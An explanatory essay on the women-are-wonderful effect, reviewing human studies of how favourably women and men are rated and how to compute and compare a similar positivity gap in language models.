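# Do language models attribute more positive traits to women than to men?

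## The effect in human raters and how it was first measured

The women-are-wonderful effect is the finding that people evaluate women in general more favourably than men in general. The social psychologists Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic named it in 1994, after questionnaire studies in which American students thought better of women as a group than of men and credited women with better traits. Language models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce the pattern. One way to find out is to ask a model much the same questions that Eagly and Mladinic asked their students. The model's answers are hard to interpret for much the same reasons as the students' answers, and for a few reasons that apply only to models.

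The result was a surprise because most people had assumed the opposite. *Moral Goodness is Gendered* (2026), a series of experiments on gender and morality, describes the accepted view before Eagly and Mladinic as being that people see men more positively than women. Women held fewer powerful positions and met discrimination at work, so it seemed to follow that people must think poorly of them. But a group can fare badly even when people think well of its members. The questionnaires of the period did not settle the matter, because some of them measured something else. Despite its name, the widely used Attitudes Toward Women Scale consists mostly of statements about women's rights and roles, and a person can think well of women and still believe that they should not have the same jobs as men.

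### Attitudes, stereotypes and traits

Eagly and Mladinic's method depends on distinguishing attitudes from stereotypes, which people blur in ordinary speech. An *attitude* is how much a person is for or against something overall. A *stereotype* is a set of beliefs about what the members of a group are like. Ashmore and Del Boca reviewed the definitions then in use and proposed that sex stereotypes are structured sets of beliefs about the personal attributes of women and of men. Under that definition, a stereotype can be flattering or accurate.

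Psychologists can express both beliefs and attitudes as numbers. *Attitudes* (2021), an introduction to the psychology of the subject, describes both as ways of categorising things, and any categorisation can be treated as an assignment of probability. Believing that women are kind then means thinking it likely that a given woman is kind. The same text cites Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, who hold that at least some beliefs can be checked against outside evidence, such as the belief that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, while most attitudes vary from person to person and are hard to check in this way. Beliefs about traits share features of both. How many women are kind is in principle a question of fact, but there is no objective instrument for measuring kindness. A study that finds a flattering stereotype of women has therefore measured what people believe without testing whether they are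 right.

A *trait* is a lasting personal quality, such as kindness or ambition. The *target* is the person or group being described, such as "women" or "the average man". *Trait assignment* means saying which traits a target has, or how strongly, by rating traits on a scale, choosing them from a list or writing them down unprompted. The *valence* of a trait is how good or bad people judge it to be, regardless of who has it. If a researcher asks how good it is for a woman to be assertive, the answer reflects opinions of both assertiveness and women, so the valence is no longer a neutral weight.

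Gender researchers sort many traits into two groups. *Communal* traits, such as kind, gentle and sensitive, express care and concern for others. *Agentic* traits, such as assertive, decisive and ambitious, express self-assertion and drive. Eagly and Steffen (1984) chose these two groups because earlier research had documented them so often. They summarized that research as showing that people generally assume men pursue agentic goals and women pursue communal ones. In *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*, a pooled analysis of American opinion polls, Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2020) treated competence (intelligent, creative) as a third group, separate from agency (ambitious, courageous) and communion (affectionate, emotional).

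Communal traits are not always positive, as the examples from the polls show. "Emotional" counts as communal, yet few people would put it in a job reference, while "courageous" is agentic and plainly a compliment. So even if people think women are more communal than men, that does not by itself show that they think women are better. Testing that requires measuring valence.

### What the students did

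Eagly and Mladinic published their first study in 1989 as *Gender Stereotypes and Attitudes Toward Women and Men*. The participants were 203 psychology students at Purdue University, who filled in questionnaires in groups of 20. The questionnaires measured both attitudes toward women and men as social categories and stereotypes about them. To measure attitudes, they asked students to rate each group on scales between opposed words such as good and bad. To measure stereotypes, they asked how likely members of each group were to have certain traits, and how good or bad each trait was.

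The study took both measurements from the same people, partly to see whether the two were related. *Affect and Cognition in Group Attitudes*, a later study of employees and their supervisors, lists several works in which feelings predicted attitudes better than beliefs did, especially when one group was judging another. It cites the 1989 study among research in which beliefs were the better predictor. It also cites a 1994 article by Eagly, Mladinic and Stacey Otto on attitudes toward women, men, Democrats and Republicans. The finding that beliefs predict better is more encouraging for anyone who plans to use traits as a test, since a trait score would be a poor guide to overall evaluation if the evaluation came mostly from feelings that the traits did not capture. Because the studies disagree, the link may not hold for every group.

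The second study, *Are Women Evaluated More Favorably Than Men?*, appeared in 1991, with Otto as third author. In it, 324 Purdue psychology students, again in groups of 20, completed a questionnaire on attitudes, beliefs and emotions. They evaluated the two categories overall, listed characteristics of each in their own words, and reported the emotions they associated with each.

Those last two measures address possible problems with relying on ratings alone. When researchers supply the traits, they also decide how many flattering communal traits and how many flattering agentic ones the students see, and an imbalance can skew the result. Students who write their own lists name the traits they actually associate with the group. The questions on emotion could reveal whether people resent or dislike women while saying pleasant things about them, which ratings alone would miss.

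### The expectancy-value score

A list of traits with a likelihood beside each one is not yet an evaluation. To turn it into one, attitude researchers use an *expectancy-value score*, an idea that goes back to the work of the psychologist Martin Fishbein in the 1960s. Take a list of n traits. Write b for how likely the rater thinks it that the target has a given trait, from 0 to 1, and e for the valence of that trait, for example from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good). Multiply the two for each trait and add up the products:

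score = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

A good trait raises the score in proportion to how likely the rater thinks the group is to have it, and a bad trait lowers the score in the same way. Many researchers divide the sum by n, the number of traits, to get a mean. Dividing only changes the units when the list of traits is fixed, but it matters more when raters list their own. A student who writes down ten mildly pleasant traits for women and five for men would give women twice the sum without thinking any better of them.

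Here is a case small enough to work by hand. The numbers are invented.

| Trait | Valence e | b, women | b, men | b × e, women | b × e, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | +3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| ambitious | +2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| arrogant | −2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Sum | | | | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Women score 2.8 and men 2.2. The *positivity gap* is the score for women minus the score for men, so a gap above zero favours women. Here it is 0.6 as a sum over the three traits, or 0.2 as a mean.

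Multiplying each trait's valence by the difference between the two likelihoods shows how much that trait contributes to the same gap. "Kind" contributes 3 × 0.2, or +0.6. "Ambitious" contributes 2 × −0.2, or −0.4. "Arrogant" contributes −2 × −0.2, or +0.4, because this rater thinks men are more likely to have a bad trait. This breakdown is always worth doing because the total alone doesn't show which traits produced it. Here, women come out ahead partly because the rater attributes a bad trait to men, even though the rater favors men on one of the two good traits.

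The total can also depend heavily on which traits the researcher lists. If the researcher replaces "kind" with "decisive", with a valence of +2 and likelihoods of 0.5 for women and 0.7 for men, the gap becomes −0.4, even though the rater's opinions have not changed.

The scale for valence needs as much care as the list. Suppose a researcher asks for valence on a scale from 1 to 7 and puts those numbers straight into the formula. "Kind" becomes 7, "ambitious" 6 and "arrogant" 2. Women now score 5.6 + 3.0 + 0.6 = 9.2, and men 4.2 + 4.2 + 1.0 = 9.4. The judgements are the same as before, but the gap has gone from +0.6 to −0.2 because "arrogant" now adds to the score, and it adds more to men's than to women's. Subtracting the midpoint of the scale first fixes this, since a neutral trait then counts for zero and a bad one lowers the score.

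The trait valences can come from the students themselves, in which case each score reflects that student's own values, or from a separate panel. A panel puts every student's beliefs on the same scale, which makes scores easier to compare but misrepresents a student who, say, considers ambition a vice. Neither method is wrong, but researchers who report a positivity gap should state which one they used.

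### What they found, and the 1994 review

In the 1989 study, students had a more favourable attitude toward women than toward men, and a more favourable stereotype of them. The 1991 study found the same for attitudes and beliefs, but the students' emotions toward women were no more favourable than their emotions toward men. The students also didn't report the negative emotions toward women that one would expect if kind words were covering dislike. Eagly, Mladinic and Otto also looked for *ambivalence*, which means holding strongly good and strongly bad views of the same group at once, so that the average looks mild, but found no sign of it.

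Students reported no difference in emotion toward women and men. The effect appeared in what they thought of women and how they rated them, which doesn't support the idea that they simply felt more warmly toward one group. The finding on hidden hostility is weaker, because a student who wants to conceal a feeling can do so as easily on a questionnaire about emotions as on one about traits. Later studies addressed that problem with indirect measures such as reaction times, and *Moral Goodness is Gendered* cites them as finding the effect too.

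Both samples were psychology students at one American university. Men and women both favoured women, but the women did so much more strongly, so a sample with a different mix of men and women would have given a different average.

The direction of the gap is much clearer than its size. The usual summaries of the 1989 and 1991 studies give no means, standard deviations or effect sizes. For example, Koenig et al. (2011), in *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?*, describe the cultural stereotype of women as in general more positive than that of men, and cite the 1994 review without giving a figure. Researchers who measure a gap in a language model therefore can't use such summaries as a human benchmark for its size.

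The name "women-are-wonderful effect" comes from the 1994 review *Are People Prejudiced Against Women?*, in which Eagly and Mladinic discussed their own results alongside those of other researchers. They wrote that in recent studies both male and female raters had evaluated women more favourably than men. Purple Motes' *no women-are-wonderful effect* (2014), a polemical blog post critical of Eagly, quotes the relevant passages with page numbers. The review covered how people evaluate women as a group, compared with how they evaluate men. The comparison matters because people rate most groups above the middle of a scale, so a favourable rating of women means little without the same people's rating of men.

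The review went much further than either study. It concluded that current research by North American social psychologists did not support the idea that people generally think badly of women "at the level of overall stereotypes or attitudes". Eagly and Mladinic were talking about women in general, and they warned in the introduction that their finding "does not mean that the millennium has arrived for women". The review's subtitle also mentions judgements of competence, a separate line of research that includes experiments in which people rate identical work under a man's or a woman's name.

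The answer to the title's question depends on what one means by prejudice. If it means a low overall opinion of women, the evidence in the review is against it. If it includes treating women worse in certain settings, people can hold a favourable stereotype of women and still be prejudiced against them. Koenig et al. argue that the stereotypes that hold women back in leadership are not mainly negative, since people regard women as the nicer, kinder sex, yet women still often meet discrimination at work. They cite a survey of 705 women at the level of vice president or above in large American companies, of whom 72% agreed that stereotypes about women's roles and abilities were a barrier to advancement.

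Early work already made it fairly plain that the favourable part of the stereotype of women is largely communal. People describe women as helpful, kind, gentle and warm. Eagly and Mladinic suggested that the good opinion of women might come from their association with nurturing qualities. The effect therefore at least partly reflects which virtues people have in mind when they think of women.

### Putting the same question to a language model

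A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. (Most models work with *tokens*, which may be whole words or parts of words, but the difference seldom matters here.) The text a user supplies is the *prompt*. To write a reply, the program picks a next word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The result is a *sampled answer*, and the same prompt can produce a different one next time.

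Suppose the prompt is "Answer yes or no: is the average woman kind?" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Over a hundred runs, about ninety answers will be "yes". A tester can therefore get the b of the expectancy-value score either by reading the probability directly, if the company that runs the model makes it available, or by sampling many answers and counting how many are "yes". For comparison, the tester repeats the prompt with "man" in place of "woman". The valences come from a separate source, and the rest of the arithmetic is the same as in the table above.

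Running one model many times differs from surveying many people, as the Purdue studies did. Answers from 203 students vary because the students have different opinions, while 203 answers from one model to the same prompt vary because the program draws words at random from a single set of probabilities. More runs give a more precise estimate of those probabilities, but they don't add participants or show how another model would answer, or how the same model would answer if the question were worded differently.

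The attitude measure also has no close counterpart in language models. A model can complete a scale from good to bad as readily as a list of traits, but both are text produced in reply to a prompt, and agreement between them does not establish that the model has an opinion of women in the way a student does. A trait test does not need to settle that question, because it records which traits the model assigns to whom, and with what probability.

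Most publicly used models are trained in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, most of it by people, and stereotypes in the writing can end up in its predictions. In the second, called *post-training*, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. They show it examples of good replies, have people rate or compare its answers, and adjust it to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Either stage could change the trait score for women or for men.

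Post-training also affects whether a score can be calculated. An assistant asked whether women or men are kinder may reply that kindness does not depend on gender, that both are equally kind, or that it would rather not generalise. The formula does not specify how to score these *no-difference answers*, so the tester must decide. Counting them as ties pulls the gap toward zero, while leaving them out bases the result only on the questions where the model chose a gender, which may not be representative.

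## The human figures to compare a model with

To claim that a model favours women "as people do", a tester needs a figure for people. Published estimates of the gap between people's ratings of women and men range from almost zero to more than a tenth of the rating scale. Researchers have asked different raters about different traits and different targets, so there is no single human gap. The tester therefore needs a figure from the study whose question is closest to the one the model will answer.

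### Cohen's d and points on the scale

Psychologists usually report such gaps as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean. Dividing by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that used different scales. If women average 60 and men 50 on a scale where the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

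Researchers can calculate d using more than one spread. If separate groups of people rate women and men, researchers divide by the spread of the ratings. If each person rates both, researchers can instead take each person's difference between the two ratings and divide the average difference by the spread of those differences. Suppose nearly every rater puts women about ten points above men, but some raters give everybody high ratings and others give everybody low ones. The first method then gives a small d because the ratings vary widely, and the second gives a very large d because the differences barely vary.

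For a language model, d can become meaningless, because a tester can reduce the random variation in its answers by lowering the temperature setting. If a model always gives the average woman 62 and the average man 61, its answers have no spread, so calculating d would require dividing by zero, even though the gap is a single point. It is therefore safer to compare people and models in points out of 100, calculated by dividing each gap by the length of its scale and multiplying by 100. This puts results from a 7-point scale and a 101-point scale in the same unit.

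### Ratings of the average woman and the average man

Study 2b of *Moral Goodness is Gendered* is the nearest human counterpart to a test in which a model rates each gender on a list of traits. The researchers registered their hypotheses on 26 December 2024 and began collecting data that day. Their 492 participants, all in the United States and half of them women, rated six targets on 17 traits, from 0 (none of the trait) to 100 (the maximum). They rated the ideal person and the average person first, then the average woman and the average man, and finally "an interesting fictional" woman and man.

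Nine of the traits were moral: caring, valuing others, kindness, purity, fairness, cooperativeness, loyalty, communality and morality in general. Three were good qualities with no moral content: capable, objective and punctual. The other five concerned agency and rules: assertive, compliant, powerful, unconventional and willful. The researchers averaged the moral traits into one score and the three good non-moral qualities into another.

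| Rating | Average woman minus average man, in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Nine moral traits together | +11.5 | 0.76 |
| The single item "morality" | +9.1 | 0.51 |
| Compliant | +10.6 | 0.50 |
| Capable, objective and punctual together | no significant difference | 0.06 |
| Willful | −4.3 | −0.21 |
| Powerful | −11.6 | −0.52 |
| Assertive | −15.8 | −0.67 |

The d of 0.76 is the mean difference between each rater's moral scores for the average woman and the average man, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences are normally distributed, a little over three quarters of the raters gave the average woman the higher score. Raters put the ideal person 26.3 points above the average person on the same traits, so the gap between women and men is a bit less than half as large.

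Raters scored women higher than men on all nine moral traits, including fairness, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and his followers had tended to attribute to men. Raters who gave a target a high score on one moral trait nearly always gave it high scores on the others, so the nine results are closer to one finding than to nine.

The difference between the ratings of women and men on capable, objective and punctual narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .067), but an equivalence test could not rule out a gap large enough to matter. There may be a small gap in favour of women that the study could not detect reliably. The study does show that women's lead on moral traits does not extend at nearly the same size to every positive trait.

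The results for fictional characters are a reason for caution when testing a model by having it write stories. The researchers expected the fictional woman to score higher on the moral traits than the fictional man, but found no significant difference (p = .14). They suggest that audiences accept more badness in characters of both genders than in real people. The word "interesting" may also have contributed, since an interesting character need not be nice.

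Female raters gave women higher moral ratings than male raters did, and the gap between ratings of women and ratings of men differed by about 3.3 points between the two groups of raters. The researchers had predicted the opposite difference.

### One question about one target

In Study 4 of the same series, the researchers randomly assigned 1,604 people to rate either the average woman or the average man on a single scale from 0 to 100 for how morally good or bad that person is. The average woman scored 8.5 points higher, with a d of 0.50. Here d is the difference divided by the spread of ratings across people, because nobody rated both targets.

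The closest match in Study 2b is the single "morality" item, where the gap was 9.1 points. The two figures are close even though participants in Study 2b rated women and men one after the other and could have evened out their ratings. This suggests that the human gap is about nine points whether or not the rater sees both targets. A model may still respond differently when both genders appear in one conversation, so the tester should present them the way the human study did.

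The participants then learned that the person had committed one of fourteen misdeeds, such as stealing from the tip jar in a coffee shop, and rated the person again. Earlier raters had judged the misdeeds to be typical of neither gender. Ratings fell by an average of 34.3 points for a woman and 28.5 for a man. *Moral Goodness is Gendered* concludes that a woman loses more moral standing than a man for the same misdeed. Female participants lowered their ratings of women more than male participants did.

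Women started 8.5 points higher and lost about 5.9 points more, so they still finished roughly 2.6 points above men. The larger drop could therefore mean only that people rate thieves nearly the same regardless of gender, and women had further to fall. The researchers instead interpret it as a stricter standard for women, because the misdeeds were identical. The averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A test of a model should record ratings both before and after the misdeed, because the change favours men while the final rating favours women.

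### Profiles, behaviours and faces

Some model tests don't mention gender in the question. A tester might ask for a description of an average person and only afterwards ask for that person's gender. Study 2a took this approach with 282 people, who rated several targets on sliders between opposed traits and then chose a cartoon of a man or a woman to show whom they had pictured. Those who chose a man rather than a woman had rated the person as rougher, more challenging, more devilish and more inclined to break rules, by 6 to 9 points out of 100. This evidence is weaker than Study 2b's because the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance, three of the four results only just reached significance, and participants may have settled on a gender only when asked.

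Study 3 is a better match for a test of which gender is more likely to have done something. It uses ratings of 1,864 actions, with about 30 raters per action on each scale. People tended to see morally better actions as more typical of women, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The link remained after the researchers allowed for how sociable, intelligent and capable the actions seemed.

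In Study 1, people looked at 350 pairs of faces, all made by adding random visual noise to one base face, and picked the one in each pair that looked more morally good, or more morally bad. Averaging their choices produced one "good" face and one "bad" face. Of the 212 other people who guessed each face's gender, 99% thought the good face was a woman's and 60% thought the bad face was a man's. The 99% figure comes from reactions to a single image, so it would make a poor numerical target for an image generator.

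### Photographs in 44 cultures

The gap is much smaller when people rate individuals they can see. Krys, Capaldi and colleagues (2018), in *Catching up with wonderful women*, reanalysed ratings that 4,519 students in 44 cultures had given to photographs of four men and four women. The instructions asked students to judge the people from their looks and did not mention gender. Students rated how well eight words fitted each face, from 1 to 7: intelligent, smart, dumb, stupid, honest, authentic, false and unnatural. The researchers reversed the scores for the negative words and averaged all eight.

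Women averaged 4.69 and men 4.59 (d = 0.16). This gap is 1.7 points out of 100, compared with 11.5 for the moral traits in Study 2b. At least two differences between the studies could explain why it is smaller. A face gives the rater information besides gender, and half of the eight words concern intelligence, while none concerns kindness. The photographs also showed only eight people, and Krys and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully control for attractiveness, so part of the overall gap could come from which people were photographed.

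That problem matters less for comparisons between cultures, since everyone rated the same eight people. Krys and colleagues combined six measures of gender equality into one score for each society, and found that the gap was smaller in more equal societies (a correlation of −0.50).

| Societies | Men, 1 to 7 | Women, 1 to 7 | Cohen's d | Gap in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten least egalitarian | 4.41 | 4.60 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
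| All 44 | 4.59 | 4.69 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| Ten most egalitarian | 4.74 | 4.78 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

Both genders get better ratings in the more egalitarian group, but the difference is larger for men (0.33 of a scale point) than for women (0.18). Across all the societies, equality correlated at 0.54 with ratings of men and at 0.25 with ratings of women, though the correlation for women was not significant. Krys and colleagues propose that this might be called a "men-are-minimized" effect at the level of cultures, because how poorly people see men varies most. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the difference between the two correlations fell just short of significance (p = .055).

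Other information about a person can matter more than gender. In *Social judgments at the intersection of class and gender across cultures*, 2,711 people in eight countries judged women and men whose occupation they knew, on a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Attitudes toward men were 0.03 lower than toward women, and a further 0.05 lower if the man was unemployed. Having a professional job instead of a manual one raised attitudes by 0.10. A tester who gives a model short biographies or job applicants should expect a human gender gap closer to these figures than to those for "the average woman".

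### Reaction times and the rater's own gender

People can adjust a rating to look fair, so some psychologists measure speed instead. In an *implicit association test*, a person sorts words with two keys as fast as possible. In one round, words for women share a key with pleasant words; in another, words for men do. Someone who is faster when words for women share the key probably associates pleasant things more closely with women than with men.

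Laurie Rudman and Stephanie Goodwin used this method in *Gender Differences in Automatic In-Group Bias* (2004). Across four experiments, women preferred their own gender much more strongly than men preferred theirs. Women with a stronger preference for their own gender also tended to have higher self-esteem and to identify more strongly as women. The men's results did not show that pattern. Psychologists expect members of most groups to prefer their own group, so such a large difference between the two sides is unusual.

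The reaction-time results support the direction of the effect, but they can't serve as a benchmark for its size. A tester can ask a model to pair female and male names with pleasant and unpleasant words, but this produces a count of pairings, and nobody has a rule for converting differences in people's sorting speed into such a count.

Rudman and Goodwin's finding matters more for choosing the human raters, since the average depends on the mix of women and men, as it did at Purdue. For the American polls, Eagly and colleagues compared female and male respondents' odds of assigning a trait to women instead of men (the number choosing women divided by the number choosing men). The odds among female respondents were 2.5 times those among male respondents for competence, 1.67 times for agency and 1.49 times for communion. With a balanced sample and separate figures for women and men, a tester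 can compare the model with a range as well as an average.

### American polls from 1946 to 2018

Many model tests offer three answers: women, men, or both equally. The right comparison for those tests is the 16 national polls that Eagly and colleagues pooled, in which respondents said whether each trait was more true of women, more true of men, or equally true of both. Their main figure excludes the "equal" answers and gives the percentage who chose women among those who chose one gender, so 50% means an even split.

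| Traits | Chose women, among those choosing a gender | Answered "equal", among all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Communal | 85% | 24% |
| Agentic | 32% | 33% |
| Competence | 64% | 39% |
| Intelligence alone | 66% | 59% |

Some of the beliefs behind these averages have changed a good deal over time. Among poll respondents who saw a difference between the sexes, the share who thought women were more communal rose from 54% in 1946 to 83% in 1989 and 97% in 2018. Beliefs about agency showed no significant trend. Beliefs about intelligence reversed direction, with 34% choosing women in 1946 and 65% in 2018.

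Intelligence also shows why the "equal" answers need their own column. According to *Polling data suggest gender stereotypes have significantly changed since 1940s* (2019), only 35% of respondents in one 1946 poll thought women and men equally intelligent. Eagly, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), reports that in 2018, 86% said equal, 9% said women and 5% said men. Those 9% are about two thirds of the people who chose a gender. A model that answers "equal" 20% of the time and chooses women in two thirds of the remaining cases would match that two-thirds share, but it would choose women in about 53% of all its answers, compared with 9% for the 2018 respondents.

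The increase in communion may reflect a change in how polls were conducted, from in-person interviews to telephone calls and then online panels. When Eagly and colleagues controlled for that change, the trend for communion was no longer significant, but the trend for competence remained. People may find it easier to say that women and men differ when no interviewer is listening.

The percentages also don't measure how positive the traits are, so a high communal figure doesn't necessarily mean a large positivity gap. When Eagly and colleagues compared the traits with likeability ratings, they found that respondents assigned the less likeable communal traits to women more often than the more likeable ones.

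### Forty nations in 2023

In January 2026 Christa Nater, David Miller, Eagly and Sabine Sczesny published a similar comparison across countries. They used polls from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023, with more than 25,000 respondents in all. The University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* summarises the results. In every nation, most respondents said women are more communal and men more agentic. In most nations, most respondents said women and men are equally competent. Belief in equal competence was more common where women earn more university degrees, and the belief that women are more communal was more common where women are more concentrated in care and service work.

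Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* reports that in nations where women held more political power, people credited women with more communion, but not with more agency. The photograph study suggests instead that stereotypes favouring women fade as societies become more equal. The two findings can both be true, because the students in the photograph study rated honesty and intelligence, while the poll respondents compared women and men in general on other traits. Because the pattern depends on the traits, a tester who puts the same questions to a model in Danish and in Urdu cannot assume in advance which language should show the larger gap.

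### Choosing a figure

| Model test | Closest human figure | Result in people |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the average woman and man on moral traits | *Moral Goodness is Gendered*, Study 2b | Women 11.5 points higher out of 100 |
| Rate the moral goodness of one target per conversation | *Moral Goodness is Gendered*, Study 4 | Women 8.5 points higher |
| Rate the traits of a fictional woman and man | *Moral Goodness is Gendered*, Study 2b | No significant gap |
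| Rate photographs for honesty and intelligence | Krys and colleagues | Women 1.7 points higher, with a range from 0.7 to 3.2 by type of society |
| Say whether a trait is truer of women, men or both | Eagly and colleagues | Among those choosing a gender in 2018, 97% chose women for communal traits and 65% for intelligence |
| Ask the same in several languages | University of Bern | Women more communal and men more agentic in all nations; competence equal in most |

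The gap between how positively people rate women and men varies with the type of trait, the culture, the rater's gender and the kind of target, and even the closest figure in this table will rarely match a new test on all four. The best comparison gives people and the model the same items, with the same wording, scale and order of targets.

A tester can do this without recruiting a new sample. *Moral Goodness is Gendered* has its materials and data online, and Eagly and colleagues have posted theirs for the polls. The tester can give a model the 17 traits of Study 2b exactly as the participants saw them and compare the answers trait by trait. The comparison might show, for example, that a model rates women kinder than men by the same margin as people do, but rates the two equally assertive where people rate men higher. The model's average across the traits might then look more favourable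 to women than people's, even though the two agree on kindness.

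## Choosing the traits

The list of traits can decide the result before a tester puts a single question to a model. Suppose a model's answers follow the common stereotype, with women more communal and men more agentic, and the two differences are equally large. Each positive communal trait then contributes 0.5 in women's favour (a valence of +2, say, times a difference in likelihood of 0.25). Each positive agentic trait contributes 0.5 in men's favour. With ten traits, the mean positivity gap is

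gap = 0.5 × (number of communal traits − number of agentic traits) / 10

| Communal traits | Agentic traits | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.3 |

The model assigns each trait in exactly the same way in all three rows.

Using equal numbers of communal and agentic traits is still a decision about how much each kind of virtue should count. The even split gives zero here only because the two differences are the same size. If communal traits favoured women by 0.6 and agentic traits favoured men by 0.3, five of each would give an average gap of +0.15 in women's favour. The gap would reach zero with one communal trait for every two agentic ones.

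Study 2b of *Moral Goodness is Gendered* shows how much the choice of traits can change the result when people do the rating. The mean gap is 11.5 points across the nine moral traits, but it falls to 6.9 when "assertive" and "powerful" are added and counted as good qualities. With only "morality", "assertive" and "powerful", the gap reverses to −6.1, even though the ratings come from the same people on the same day.

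Traits that people assign equally to both genders also affect the mean gap. Adding ten of them to the 8-to-2 list halves it, from 0.3 to 0.15, and leaves the sum at 3. Two testers can therefore report very different means for the same model if only one of them includes neutral traits such as "punctual" and "tidy".

### Three results from the 1970s

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Much of their work used the Adjective Check List, a set of 300 adjectives for describing personality. John Williams and Susan Bennett (1975) asked 50 male and 50 female students which of the adjectives went with men and which with women. At least 75% of each sex agreed on 33 male adjectives and 30 female ones. Lowering the cut-off to 60% made the lists about three times as long, with 98 male adjectives and 83 female ones, and left 119 that belonged clearly to neither.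 A strict cut-off keeps only the traits on which a difference is most likely.

In 1977, Williams and Deborah Best reported that the adjectives in the male and female stereotypes did not differ in overall favourability. Williams and colleagues recount in a later paper that he and Best then had students in 25 countries judge whether people in their culture associated each of the 300 adjectives, or its translation, more with men or with women.

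The 1977 result seems to contradict what Eagly and Mladinic found at Purdue twelve years later. Opinions may have changed in between, but the methods also differ. Sorting adjectives into male and female ones ignores how much more likely people think a trait is in one gender than in the other, so an adjective they assign slightly more often to women counts as much as one they assign almost only to women. An expectancy-value score gives the latter far more weight, so the same opinions could produce a tie by one method and a gap by the other.

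In a much more famous study of the period, mental health clinicians described a healthy man more positively than a healthy woman. The psychologist Inge Broverman and her colleagues asked clinicians in Massachusetts to describe a healthy man, a healthy woman or a healthy adult of unspecified sex. According to a column in the NZ Herald, the clinicians rated each person on scales between opposites such as "very passive" and "very active", or "tactful" and "blunt". They described the healthy adult much as they described the man. Many readers took these results to mean that clinicians considered women less healthy by nature.

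Thomas Widiger and Shirley Settle disputed that reading in 1987, in *Broverman et al. revisited: An artifactual sex bias*. They attributed the result to an imbalance in the questionnaire, which had 27 *male-valued* items, where the masculine end of the scale is the desirable one, and 11 *female-valued* items, where the feminine end is. A clinician who thought equally well of both sexes but expected each to lean toward its own stereotype would put the healthy man at the desirable end on 27 items and the healthy woman on 11. The same clinician would presumably put a healthy adult at the desirable end on every item, so the adult would match the man on 27 items and the woman on 11. The imbalance alone would therefore produce both of the study's main findings.

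The 27-to-11 ratio looks more like a feature of one questionnaire than a discovery about stereotypes. In *Sex-Role Stereotypes*, Broverman, Vogel and colleagues (1972) reported that people value masculine characteristics positively more often than feminine ones, with the valued masculine traits centring on competence and the valued feminine traits on warmth and expressiveness. The imbalance would be accurate if their items fairly sampled everything people believe about women and men. But Williams and Best started from a larger set of adjectives, compiled for describing personality in general, and found no such advantage for men. Even if the ratio were accurate, it would describe the stereotypes, and would not show that clinicians held a low opinion of women's mental health.

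### Words that differ in two ways at once

A single pair of words can also be uneven. "Strong" and "weak" are opposites in strength, but "strong" is also a compliment and "weak" usually isn't. *Implicit Self-Concept and Evaluative Implicit Gender Stereotypes* (Rudman, Greenwald and McGhee, 2001) examines the effect of mixing strength and positivity in a test.

The study used the implicit association test, in which people sort words with two keys. In the first experiment, with 103 students, each sex showed only the stereotype that favoured it. Men were on average 155 milliseconds faster when male names shared a key with words such as "power" and "bold", and female names with words such as "timid", than when the pairing was reversed. For women the difference was 5 milliseconds. With warm and cold words, women were 169 milliseconds faster when female names shared a key with the warm words, while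 men were 56 milliseconds faster when male names did.

Rudman and her colleagues suspected that the valence of the words was responsible. For a second experiment, with 51 students, they wrote three new versions of the strength test in which the strong and weak words were about equally good or bad. One set "mighty" against "gentle", another "loud" against "quiet", and the third "violent" against "feeble". This time both sexes linked men with strength in every version. The difference between male and female students shrank from a *d* of 1.16 to 0.48 but remained statistically significant.

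Those two figures come from different groups of students, and 51 is a small sample. The third experiment makes the explanation more convincing. Rudman and colleagues used the original words again with 62 students at another university, and the large difference between men (*d* = 1.28) and women (0.19) reappeared.

Matching words on valence can, however, change their meaning in other ways. Rudman and colleagues used "gentle" as a pleasant word for weakness, but most gender researchers would call it communal, so that version of the test partly compared strength with warmth. The neutral and negative versions gave the same pattern, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the pleasant one. Still, anyone who matches words on one quality needs to check that another hasn't changed.

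The finding about male and female students does not apply to language models, which have no gender of their own to favour, but the problem with the words still does. If a model pairs men with "strong" and women with "weak", the tester can't tell whether the pairing concerns strength or favourability until the same pattern appears with words for strength and weakness that are equally favourable.

### Building a list

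The safest starting point is a *normed pool*, a large set of words for which researchers have already collected ratings. The Adjective Check List is one source of words, and Norman Anderson's 1968 list gives likeableness ratings for 555 words. Both lists describe people in general. Researchers chose the traits in some other pools because they are associated with gender, and a list drawn from one of those will tend to produce larger differences per trait.

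The Bem Sex Role Inventory is the best known of the gendered trait pools. Bem (1974) classed a trait as masculine if judges thought it more desirable in American society for a man than for a woman, and as feminine if they thought the reverse. Her feminine items include "warm" and "tender", but also "shy" and "yielding", so they can't be used as a set of positive, communal traits. *Gender role identity, personality factors, and psychiatric symptoms among American adults* cites a 1992 study that found both positive and negative traits on the feminine scale, and more recent work in which most people disagreed with some of the inventory's masculine and feminine labels.

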